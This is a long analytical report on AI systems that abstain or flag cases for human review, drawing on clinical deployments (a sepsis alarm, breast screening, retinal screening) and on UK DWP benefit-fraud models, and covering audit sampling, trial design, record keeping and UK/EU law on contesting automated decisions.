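If the true number of missed claims is 400, an audit of 50 claims would find none of them about four times out of five. An audit of 3,000 would find about 13. The agency could then estimate that the model had missed between about 215 and 690 claims, and therefore catches between 70% and 88% of ineligible claims.

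An agency that can't afford 3,000 audits can audit a larger share of the claims where it expects errors. It might audit 1,000 of the 10,000 cleared claims closest to the cut-off and 500 of the other 83,500. Each audited claim then represents 10 claims in the first group and 167 in the second. If investigators find 20 errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 200 + 167 = 367 missed claims. Nearly half of that estimate comes from a single case, so the agency should be careful not to make the second sample too small.

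### Including the reviewer in the test

The model's results are still only part of the system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing AI agents together with the people who check their work. They work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In the simplest version of their method, the agent finishes a case, and its confidence determines whether its answer stands or goes to a person:

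overall success = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is coverage, *a* is the success rate on the answers that stand, and *h* is the success rate on the cases that people handle. For the gut images at 25% coverage, *c* × *a* is 0.25 × 0.852, or 21.3%. The rest depends on the reviewers:

| Reviewers' success on deferred images | Overall success |
|---|---|
| 63% | 68% (same as never abstaining) |
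| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% |

Reviewers would have to be right on about 92% of the deferred images for overall accuracy to reach 90%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that an organisation can check whether its staff meet it. They warn that a reviewer's usual success rate may overstate their success on deferred cases, which are likely to be harder.

Their procedure also tests the chosen cut-off on fresh cases, which an agency with a cap on selective risk should do too. The system passes only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above the target. With a target of 76%, for example, a system that succeeded on 312 of 400 cases (78%) would fail, because the lower end is about 74%.

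Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone's kidneys were injured soon after a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach the target of 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in workload. The review percentages partly depend on assumptions about how well reviewers do. A 76% target also still allows nearly a quarter of the results to be wrong.

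The formula needs one change for a system that only gives signals. In READY's simplest version, the agent's confident answers stand without review, but here a caseworker decides the claims that get a signal as well as those that get an abstention notice. So *a* should be her success rate when she sees a signal, and *h* her success rate when she sees a notice. The agency has to measure *h* with the real notice on the screen, because clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gave fewer needed treatments after such a notice than when they worked without AI.

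A good trial would randomly assign claims to three groups: no software, a signal on every claim, and signals from a system that can abstain. Independent investigators would then check a random sample from each group. The agency could compare wrongful refusals, missed claims, staff time and waiting time to learn whether abstention had improved the decisions or only the model's statistics.

### Signs of failure in use

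A system that passes its test can still fail later or somewhere else. Kutlu and colleagues chose confidence thresholds that kept 70% of cases in a group of 15 patients, then applied them unchanged to the larger group of 118. Two models kept somewhat more cases than intended, but the third kept only 40.7%. Some of that difference may be chance, since the thresholds were based on only 15 patients. But with the third model, a radiology department that had planned to review 30% of scans would have had to review almost 60%.

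An abstention rate is easy to monitor because nobody has to know the right answers. If a system normally abstains on 6.5% of 10,000 claims a week, the count should fall between about 575 and 725 in nearly every week. A count of 900 or 300 would need an explanation. The low count could mean that an update has made the model overconfident.

A steady rate proves little, as HMRC found when the period covered by its travel data grew to five years and the share of claimants matched hardly changed. An agency should therefore watch for several other signs:

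| Sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The reasons for abstaining change while the total stays the same | One data source has improved and another has broken |
| Abstentions rise in one region or group | A new form, rule or type of claimant that the model has not seen |
| Staff confirm fewer of the most confident flags | The scores no longer match real frequencies |
| Audits find more errors among cleared claims | The model is missing a new kind of case |
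| Caseworkers clear nearly every abstained claim, or take much less time over each | They have begun to treat "not assessed" as "nothing wrong" |
| The abstention queue grows every week | Deferral has become a delay, and claimants are bearing the cost |

To find the cause, the agency can run the same few hundred settled claims through the system every week. If the results for these claims change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while the abstention rate on live claims changes, the cause is more likely to be the new claims or the records that arrive with them. The agency should also decide in advance who can switch off the signals for an affected group, so that a problem a caseworker notices doesn't have to wait for the next annual evaluation.

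## Results from clinics using systems that can abstain

Systems that can abstain have already assessed real patients in hospitals and clinics. Three are well documented: a sepsis alarm in California, a breast-screening tool in Germany and an eye-screening tool in Thailand. Each withheld its answer on a large share of cases. The downside of withholding an answer depended mostly on what happened to the patient next.

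### A sepsis alarm that checks for unfamiliar data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts early. COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour whether a patient is about to develop it. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe its abstention rule, which is a check for unfamiliar inputs:

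1. The model condenses the patient's vital signs, blood tests and other details into a short list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. If at most 5% of the cases in each set are at least as unusual as the new one, it marks the hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

They trained and tested the model on past records of 515,720 patients from two hospital systems. These are the shares of hours that it marked indeterminate:

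| | Hours without sepsis | Hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

The rule abstained less often on septic patients partly because the developers chose the reference sets to avoid missing sepsis. In a typical test group, only 1.1% of septic patients had every relevant hour marked indeterminate.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the abstentions with cutting false alarms by 77% to 85%. In intensive care at Emory University, a 20-bed unit would have had a false alarm about every 70 minutes with COMPOSER and every 10 minutes with a simpler neural network. But COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, among other differences, so some of the improvement may not come from abstaining. If false alarms fell by 85% and the model caught as much sepsis as before, the share of alarms that were correct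 should have risen from 23% to about 67%. The paper reports 24.3%, so the false alarm reduction and the share of correct alarms are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

The developers admit that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest splitting the indeterminate cases by cause so that, for example, a doctor might order more blood tests when data are missing.

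### Fewer deaths than expected in San Diego

In December 2022, two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, to alert nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. An alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above a threshold. Nurses could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They chose the last reply for over half the alerts.

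After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for season, patients' health and other factors had predicted 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference is about 22 deaths. Patients received the full recommended package of early sepsis care in 53.4% of cases, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

The estimate of 22 fewer deaths depends heavily on the model's forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points from 10.3% before the launch, which accounts for about nine of the 22. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

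The estimate of 22 deaths prevented also looks high given the number of alerts. Nurses received about 235 a month. If one in five was right, as in the earlier tests, the alerts flagged roughly 220 septic patients during the study. About 25 of those patients would have died at the predicted rate, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The live alerts may have been right more often or flagged sicker patients. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the launch made staff more alert to sepsis in general.

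Another possible explanation is that the alerts changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so if nurses' warnings led doctors to test and treat more mildly ill people, the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. The later period was mostly winter, which could account for the rise, and the patients were about equally ill on average in both periods.

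The article does not report how often COMPOSER abstained in live use or describe a separate notice for indeterminate patients. A nurse who opened such a patient's chart therefore probably saw no alert, just as she would for a low-risk patient. If so, she was not told that the system had abstained, although she needed to know.

A 2025 follow-up, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describes a step added for patients whose COMPOSER score falls in a range where its alerts are seldom right. For these patients, a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it. The step doesn't apply to indeterminate patients, because they have no score.

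### Breast scans without a label

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every scan independently. If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 screening sites that added software from the company Vara. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

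The software gave each scan a score from 0 to 1 but acted only on the lowest and highest scores. It labelled the least suspicious 56.7% of scans "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared a warning, called the safety net, which appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. Radiologists read the other 42% or so as usual, with neither a label nor a warning.

Radiologists can infer a higher risk of cancer when the software doesn't label a scan normal. Based on the published counts, about 0.2 in every 1,000 women whose scans it rated normal had cancer, compared with 14 in every 1,000 of the others. By contrast, when COMPOSER abstains by marking an hour indeterminate, that hour is less likely than average to come from a septic patient. Staff who move between two such systems could easily misinterpret one system's abstentions.

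After statistical adjustment, doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net warnings, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the scans that the software had labelled normal.

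Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit. Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether fewer of them develop cancers between screenings.

### How radiologists' choices skewed the comparison

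Each scan's group depended on whether the radiologist chose to read it in Vara's viewer, and the "normal" label was visible in the list before they chose. Some radiologists read the normal scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because group discussions of suspicious scans were easier when everyone had used the same software.

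This put more of the easy scans in the AI group and more of the cancers in the control group. The published counts show how much the choice matters:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans rated normal by the software | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, all scans | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, scans not rated normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, all scans | 44.5 | 38.4 |
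| Women recalled per 1,000, scans not rated normal | 91.6 | 69.9 |

Before any adjustment, the software's apparent advantage in finding cancer is only 8%, because the AI group had fewer scans with cancer. Among scans not rated normal, the advantage is 25%.

The recall figures are more worrying. The AI group had more recalls, both overall and among scans with the same rating. The study finds a small reduction only after also adjusting for which radiologists read each scan. That adjustment is right if the radiologists who recall more women also preferred Vara's viewer, but the conclusion that the software found more cancer without more recalls depends on the adjustment.

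Eisemann and colleagues used a method that gives most weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group. When they tested it with a placebo in place of the AI, the method showed almost no effect, as it should. It could still miss a bias within the unlabelled scans, for example if radiologists switched viewers for the ones that looked hardest.

The share of scans that get no label may also change in another country. Vara used past German scans to set thresholds that would label about 60% of scans normal, and the actual share was close to that. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's mammography system on live cases without letting it affect care, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the thresholds needed resetting.

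### Retinal photographs that the system rejected

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. When Google Health tried out an AI system to screen for it in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Before the system was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, who usually replied within one to two weeks. The new system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

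The system rejected any photograph below a quality threshold, because blur or a dark patch might hide signs of disease. It rejected more than a fifth of all photographs, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Staff told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's pay or finding a lift.

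For these patients the new system was worse than the old one. Previously a specialist would have looked at the poor photograph and might have found it good enough. Now the rejection led to a referral. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) says the extra work lengthened visits at already overburdened clinics. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the travel and expense of a possible referral.

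The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records and referred only the patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The model still abstained, but fewer patients had to travel when it did.

Clearing everyone with a poor photograph would not have been safe either. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* did not test AI, but it followed 3,567 people in Scotland's screening programme whose first photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it and 28.4% still had unreadable photographs. If the same proportions held in Thailand, automatically referring 200 patients with unreadable photographs would send about 123 on a needless trip and find at least 20 with the disease. This is a rough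 estimate, because some of the Scottish cases may have developed between screenings.

People also disagree about which photographs are readable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that human readers in an American programme rejected from 3% to 27% of images, so a rejection rate above 20% is not unusual in itself. The problem in Thailand was that patients had to travel as a direct result of a rejection.

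A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system's accuracy between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. It reported an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the retina, unreadable images or poor eyesight. This total combines disease with abstention, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph.

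### Who paid for the abstentions

| | Sepsis alarm | Breast screening | Retinal screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | About 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% with it, in tests on past records | About 42% of scans | Over 20% of photographs |
| What happened next | Usual care, apparently with no notice | Two radiologists read the scan as usual | At first a referral, later a specialist's review |
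| Main cost | Sepsis that staff might notice late | Radiologists' time, much as before | Travel, lost work and repeated photographs |
| Who bore it | Patients | The screening programme | Patients and nurses |

Germany had the highest abstention rate, but abstaining probably had the smallest disadvantage there. The programme already had two radiologists read every scan, so an abstention only meant that the software saved them no time. The median reading time was 30 seconds for an unlabelled scan and 16 seconds for one labelled normal. The researchers could not time the control group, so they don't know whether an unlabelled scan took longer to read than it would have without the software.

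That could change if a programme used the labels to cut staff. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans, reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The remaining radiologists would then read only the scans most likely to show cancer, and the study did not test whether they would read them as well as they do now.

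The downside of abstaining is hardest to see in San Diego. If a septic patient's data were too unusual for COMPOSER to score and no nurse noticed, the records would show only that treatment was late. In Thailand the downside was obvious because patients complained and nurses had to deal with them.

### A trial that would isolate abstention

None of these studies compared a model that could abstain with the same model made to answer every case. The San Diego study compared two periods, and nurses also received training and feedback during the later one. PRAIM compared scans read with Vara's viewer to scans read without it. The Thai fieldwork had no comparison group. If COMPOSER did save lives, the cause could have been good alerts, extra attention to sepsis, or fewer false alarms because the system abstained, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

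Retinal screening would be a good place to find out, because rejections are common and an eye examination can establish the truth. The trial could work as follows:

1. Every clinic uses the same model and the same quality threshold.
2. When the system would reject a photograph, a computer randomly assigns the patient to one of the groups below.
3. The nurse records whether she would refer the patient.
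4. A specialist who doesn't know the group, the model's output or the nurse's decision then examines the patient's eyes at the same clinic.

| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| Best guess | The nurse sees the model's answer, as if there were no quality threshold |
| Notice | The nurse sees "Not assessed: photograph too dark" |
| Notice and review | The nurse sees the same notice and gets a remote specialist's opinion on the photograph before she decides |

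Comparing "best guess" with "notice" would measure the effect of withholding the answer, and comparing "notice" with "notice and review" would measure the value of a better fallback. The examination in step 4 protects patients from a bad guess. The researchers should count missed disease and needless referrals separately, and record staff time and how long each patient would have waited for a decision.

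If 10,000 patients took part and the system rejected photographs from 2,000, each group would have about 670 people. Perhaps 14% of them, or about 93 per group, would have retinopathy, judging by the Scottish patients who later had readable photographs. A trial of that size could detect a rise in missed disease from 10% to about 26%, but not from 10% to 15%.

The trial randomises only patients with rejected photographs because everyone else would get the same treatment in all three groups and would dilute the result. The same problem would be much larger in a sepsis trial. If better handling of abstentions halved deaths among the 1.1% of septic patients whom COMPOSER never scored, deaths among all septic patients would fall by only about 0.06 percentage points. A trial that included all septic patients would need around 4 million per group to detect that. A trial of just the unscored patients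 would need about 370 per group, but hospitals would have to see some 68,000 septic patients to find them. A sepsis trial should therefore measure something more sensitive than deaths, such as the time until a patient gets antibiotics.

Nurses who know that the system rejects poor photographs may trust its other answers more, and they would carry that trust over to patients in every group. Randomising patients within a clinic would therefore miss this effect. To measure it, researchers would also have to randomise whole clinics, giving some a system that always answers and others one that can abstain. They should assign the clinics before anyone sees the model's output, and analyse each clinic in its assigned group even if some nurses go back to emailing photographs to a specialist.

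## Letting people contest a signal, and what the law requires

The Thai patients knew the system had rejected their photographs, so they could complain. A benefit claimant may never learn that software flagged her claim, let alone which record triggered the flag. To contest the flag, she needs to know about it, and the agency must have kept enough detail for someone else to check what happened.

### What to record

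The agency should save this detail when the software produces its output, because data files and models change and nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later. Take the warehouse claimant from the earlier sections, after the late payroll file raised the probability to 96%. Her record might look like this:

| Item | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Car park permit list; payroll file for April to June, matched to her by name and year of birth | The wages belong to someone else |
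| Probability | 96%, from 12 correct flags out of 40 and a payroll factor of 50 | The 40 earlier cases were unlike hers |
| Evidence grade | Moderate, because staff had checked few similar flags | Both records came from one source |
| Rule applied | Version 7: flag if the whole range (here 92% to 98%) is above 90% | The system used an old cut-off |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the screen, with the time | The screen hid a missing record |
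| What the reviewer did | Opened the payroll file, did not call the employer, wrote to the claimant | Nobody checked whose wages they were |

Abstentions need the same record, or a later caseworker may take "not assessed" for an old suspicion.

Reviewers should sometimes see less than the system records. Since 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine learning model to flag requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that caseworkers get a mix of high-risk and control-group requests without the risk scores, and don't know whether the model flagged a request. This guards against automation bias, but it also means that caseworkers can't tell a claimant why her request was held up. Whoever handles complaints therefore needs access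 to a log that caseworkers don't see.

Poor records make mistakes slow to correct. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, DWP wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid, and flawed guidance led it to pursue some of them for debts. Identifying everyone affected will take about two years and a review of 200,000 cases. AI did not cause these mistakes. But if each file had stated which guidance staff applied and how it changed the result, a database search might have replaced much of that review.

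### One disputed flag

Suppose the payroll entry is wrong. The claimant did work at the warehouse, but she left in February, before her claim began, and kept her parking permit. In April the warehouse hired another woman with the same name and year of birth. The dispute could go as follows:

1. The agency writes to the claimant that payroll data appear to show warehouse wages from April to June, and asks whether they are hers. It keeps paying her and gives her a month to reply.
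2. She answers that she left in February. She can't prove that she had no job there in April, because employers don't issue documents saying so.
3. The agency asks the employer for the tax number of the person it paid. The number belongs to the other woman, and the employer confirms that the claimant left in February.
4. A second caseworker, who has not seen the first one's conclusion, reads the file and finds no undeclared wages. The agency tells the claimant so in writing, which nobody did for Angela Lipps.
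5. The software scores the claim again without the wrong entry and with the employer's reply. The probability falls to about 2%.

The agency still has to keep the error out of later scoring. It must detach the wages from her file and block the match, or next month's payroll file will attach them again. If her case is already in the training data as "ineligible", that label has to change. So does anything the software calculated from the mistake, such as a "previously investigated" marker that would make her next claim look riskier. The agency should also tell any other body that received the flag about the error. It can keep a copy of the original record for complaints and audits, locked so that the scoring software can't read it.

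Removing one case from tens of thousands will barely change a trained model. But other claimants matched by name may have the same problem, so the agency should find and correct all of these cases before it retrains the model. DWP feeds the outcomes of reviews back into its advances model. If a claimant later overturns a rejection, DWP has to feed that result back too, or the model will learn from the wrong outcome.

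EU and UK data protection law supports much of this procedure. People can have inaccurate data corrected and can restrict its use while an organisation checks a disputed fact. The organisation must tell those who received the data about any correction or restriction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. These rights are less helpful when people dispute a definition, such as whether two people form a household, because there may be no correct value to record. In that case, the file should include both accounts.

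People also need a clear way to start a challenge. Universal Credit claimants must usually ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can appeal to a tribunal. *You reap what you code* (2024), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found that claimants make this formal request in the same online journal they use to rearrange appointments, and that gatekeeping can deter them before a decision maker has looked at the case.

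### When a signal counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

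A company that only supplies scores can still be making automated decisions under EU law. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and a lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. Without this rule, there would be a gap in the law, because only the lender would count as having made the decision, and it could not explain the score. SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to do so.

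The legal position of a review-support signal therefore depends on what reviewers do with it. If caseworkers investigate every flag and reject three quarters of them, it is hard to call the flag the decision. If they confirm nearly all of them after looking for two minutes, the agency may have trouble arguing that people decided. A high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question, since reviewers should usually agree with an accurate signal. The agency could learn more by adding some flags it knows are wrong and counting how many the caseworkers catch. SCHUFA involved two separate organisations, so a court might treat a flag differently if it stays inside one agency, although the same concern about token human involvement would arise.

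The UK changed its version of the rule in February 2026, when a new test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to learn about a significant automated decision, respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it. The UK data protection regulator has long advised organisations to check whether reviewers have the authority and competence to overrule the system, and whether they weigh other information. A caseworker who can't open the payroll file would probably not meet that standard.

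### Accuracy, oversight and explanations

The EU's AI Act applies even when a person really makes the decision. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits, count as high-risk under the Act, and this probably includes fraud flags like the ones in these examples. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, along with known conditions that could affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and decide to disregard the output. The agency using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months, though a benefit appeal can last longer.

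A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike under Article 22, they don't have to show that the human involvement was only a formality.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to benefits systems in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before the postponed rules apply.

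The United States has no general equivalent. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. Revised guidance on clinical decision support, issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2026, recommends describing the data, logic and validation in plain language and pointing out missing or corrupted inputs. The breast-screening and retinal tools in the previous section would not qualify for the 2016 exemption because they analyse images. The sepsis alarm probably would not either, since a nurse in an emergency may not have time to review the basis for it.

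None of these rules expressly requires a system to abstain or to grade its evidence. The AI Act lets a human decline to use an output, but it doesn't require the software to withhold one. The FDA's advice on missing inputs comes closest to a "not assessed" notice. An agency could therefore use a system that scores every claim and still comply, if the scores were accurate enough and people could properly review them. However, developers must list the conditions that harm accuracy, and those would be a good first set of cases on which to abstain.

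### The Universal Credit trial

DWP confirmed in 2026 that it was testing a machine learning model to help select existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, an agent asks for evidence, usually online, and then interviews the claimant by telephone. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. In the period the National Audit Office examined, DWP used simple rules or random selection to choose claims.

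According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, DWP says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. DWP's most senior official, Sarah Healey, said the trial would operate under existing safeguards and DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Staff will still make every decision on a selected claim.

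The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, and that historical data could pass on such biases. It also worries about the stress on people whose claims turn out to be correct, because only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. In *Targeted case reviews*, Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) questioned whether DWP could look for errors on this scale without harming people who depend on the money. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They raised significant questions about fair process, though so few interviews can't show how common the problems are.

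The 21% is correct. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. About 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The incorrect claims include people whom DWP had underpaid, so the share with an overpayment was below 21%. The data also end before the reported trial, so they cover the old selection methods rather than the new model.

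It is harder to tell whether targeting worked. In 2024–25, reviews found errors in 20% of claims, compared with 24% in the random sample that DWP uses for its annual statistics. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones. According to DWP's equality analysis, targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. These figures would be consistent if random reviews that ignored small errors found a problem in only about 8% of claims. DWP already reviews some claims at random, so it could publish those results alongside the results for claims the model selected, using the same definition of an error.

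Official evidence supports part of the complaint about bias. DWP's assessment of the advances model for 2024–25 found that it over-referred non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over. Public Law Project, a legal charity, says in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* that the model also discriminated against disabled people. The assessment can neither confirm nor rule this out, because too few claimants had answered DWP's equality questionnaire to test for it. The advances model was also about three times as effective as a random control group at identifying fraud risk. The new model does a different job, so these results don't show whether it is fair or how well it performs.

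### How much to disclose

Keeping some criteria secret makes sense because publishing them would make the flags less accurate. For example, if a system flags several claims made from one device, a gang that learned this could buy more phones, while a family sharing a tablet would still get flagged.

Other criteria are already public. DWP can now require banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits against a list of indicators. Flanagan reports in *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* that DWP will not publish the full list but has given two examples. One is having more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit. That limit is a rule of the benefit, so disclosing the indicator reveals little, although a dishonest claimant might move savings to an account that the check doesn't cover.

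DWP's record is a reason to doubt blanket secrecy. It withheld its early 2024 fairness results for the advances model, saying that publication would weaken the model, and stated in its accounts that the results raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination. After MPs pressed for the results, DWP shared them in a private briefing in June 2025. The next month it published its newer assessment, which revealed disparities by age and nationality, and it kept using the model. Nobody has shown whether fraudsters learned anything useful from the assessment. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Even if publication had made the model useless, the direct loss would have been under £2 million a year, though DWP says its wider controls prevented much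 more fraud.

A person flagged by a model needs different information than the public does. The warehouse claimant can dispute the wages attributed to her if she knows the employer, the months and the source, and she doesn't need the model's weights. DWP gives claimants less information than this about its models. In the parliamentary answer *Social Security Benefits*, Western (2025) said that DWP's Personal Information Charter explains to claimants how the department uses machine learning, but a claimant can't learn from a general document why her claim was chosen.

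Knowing about the wages would not help the claimant show that the model unfairly flags people of her age or nationality. To check for that, an independent auditor needs the criteria, the weights and the results for each group. The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025, in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of an automated decision. A company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Providing only a formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. EU countries can restrict this right by law, for instance to protect fraud investigations, and the ruling does not bind British courts.

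An agency could publish its data sources, error rates and results by group, give each flagged person the records about them, and show the full model only to auditors. It should also keep choosing some claims for review at random, since fraudsters can't learn to avoid random selection.

### Who should have to prove what

Missed errors are expensive. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at £6.7 billion in 2025–26. Claimants know things about their lives that official records don't contain, so it is reasonable to ask them questions. Some claimants gain from a review, because people across all benefits received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for that year.

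A rough calculation shows how much burden these savings could justify. DWP estimates that reviews up to March 2025 saved £1,168 million, and the National Audit Office estimates that they cost around £358 million. The net gain is about £700 for each review, or £890 for each person whose claim was correct. The programme looks worthwhile if a review takes such a person an afternoon of paperwork, but not if it costs her a month's rent. The savings figure depends partly on DWP's guess at how long each overpayment would have continued. The average burden also matters less to a family than whether its own payments stop.

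Most of the harm therefore comes from suspending people who have not yet shown that they are eligible. Big Issue reported in January 2024 that DWP had stopped automatically suspending payments to accounts that its software flagged as suspicious. People who request advances still wait for a caseworker to respond to the referral, with a median delay of one day. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, about the new bank checks, states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". If so, people should not have to prove their innocence to keep their income just because they were flagged.

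Britain's highest court suggested a better way to divide the work in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004). Lady Hale described benefit claims as a cooperative investigation, in which the department asks the right questions and finds what it can in its own records, while claimants supply what only they know. The burden of proof matters only if something is still unknown after that investigation. In the warehouse case, the agency should get the tax number from the employer, and the claimant should say when she left.

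A claimant's failure to reply to a letter is weak evidence that they are ineligible. In the claims example, the odds that a typical flagged claimant is ineligible are 16 to 49. If ineligible claimants are twice as likely as eligible ones to ignore a letter, no reply raises those odds to 32 to 49, a probability of about 40%, so the claimant is still probably eligible. Some people don't reply because they are ill, have moved or can't find a document. DWP's agents can pause a review if a claimant is in hospital, and can call a vulnerable claimant before asking for evidence. Before it stops a payment, an agency could make a similar call to everyone who has not replied.
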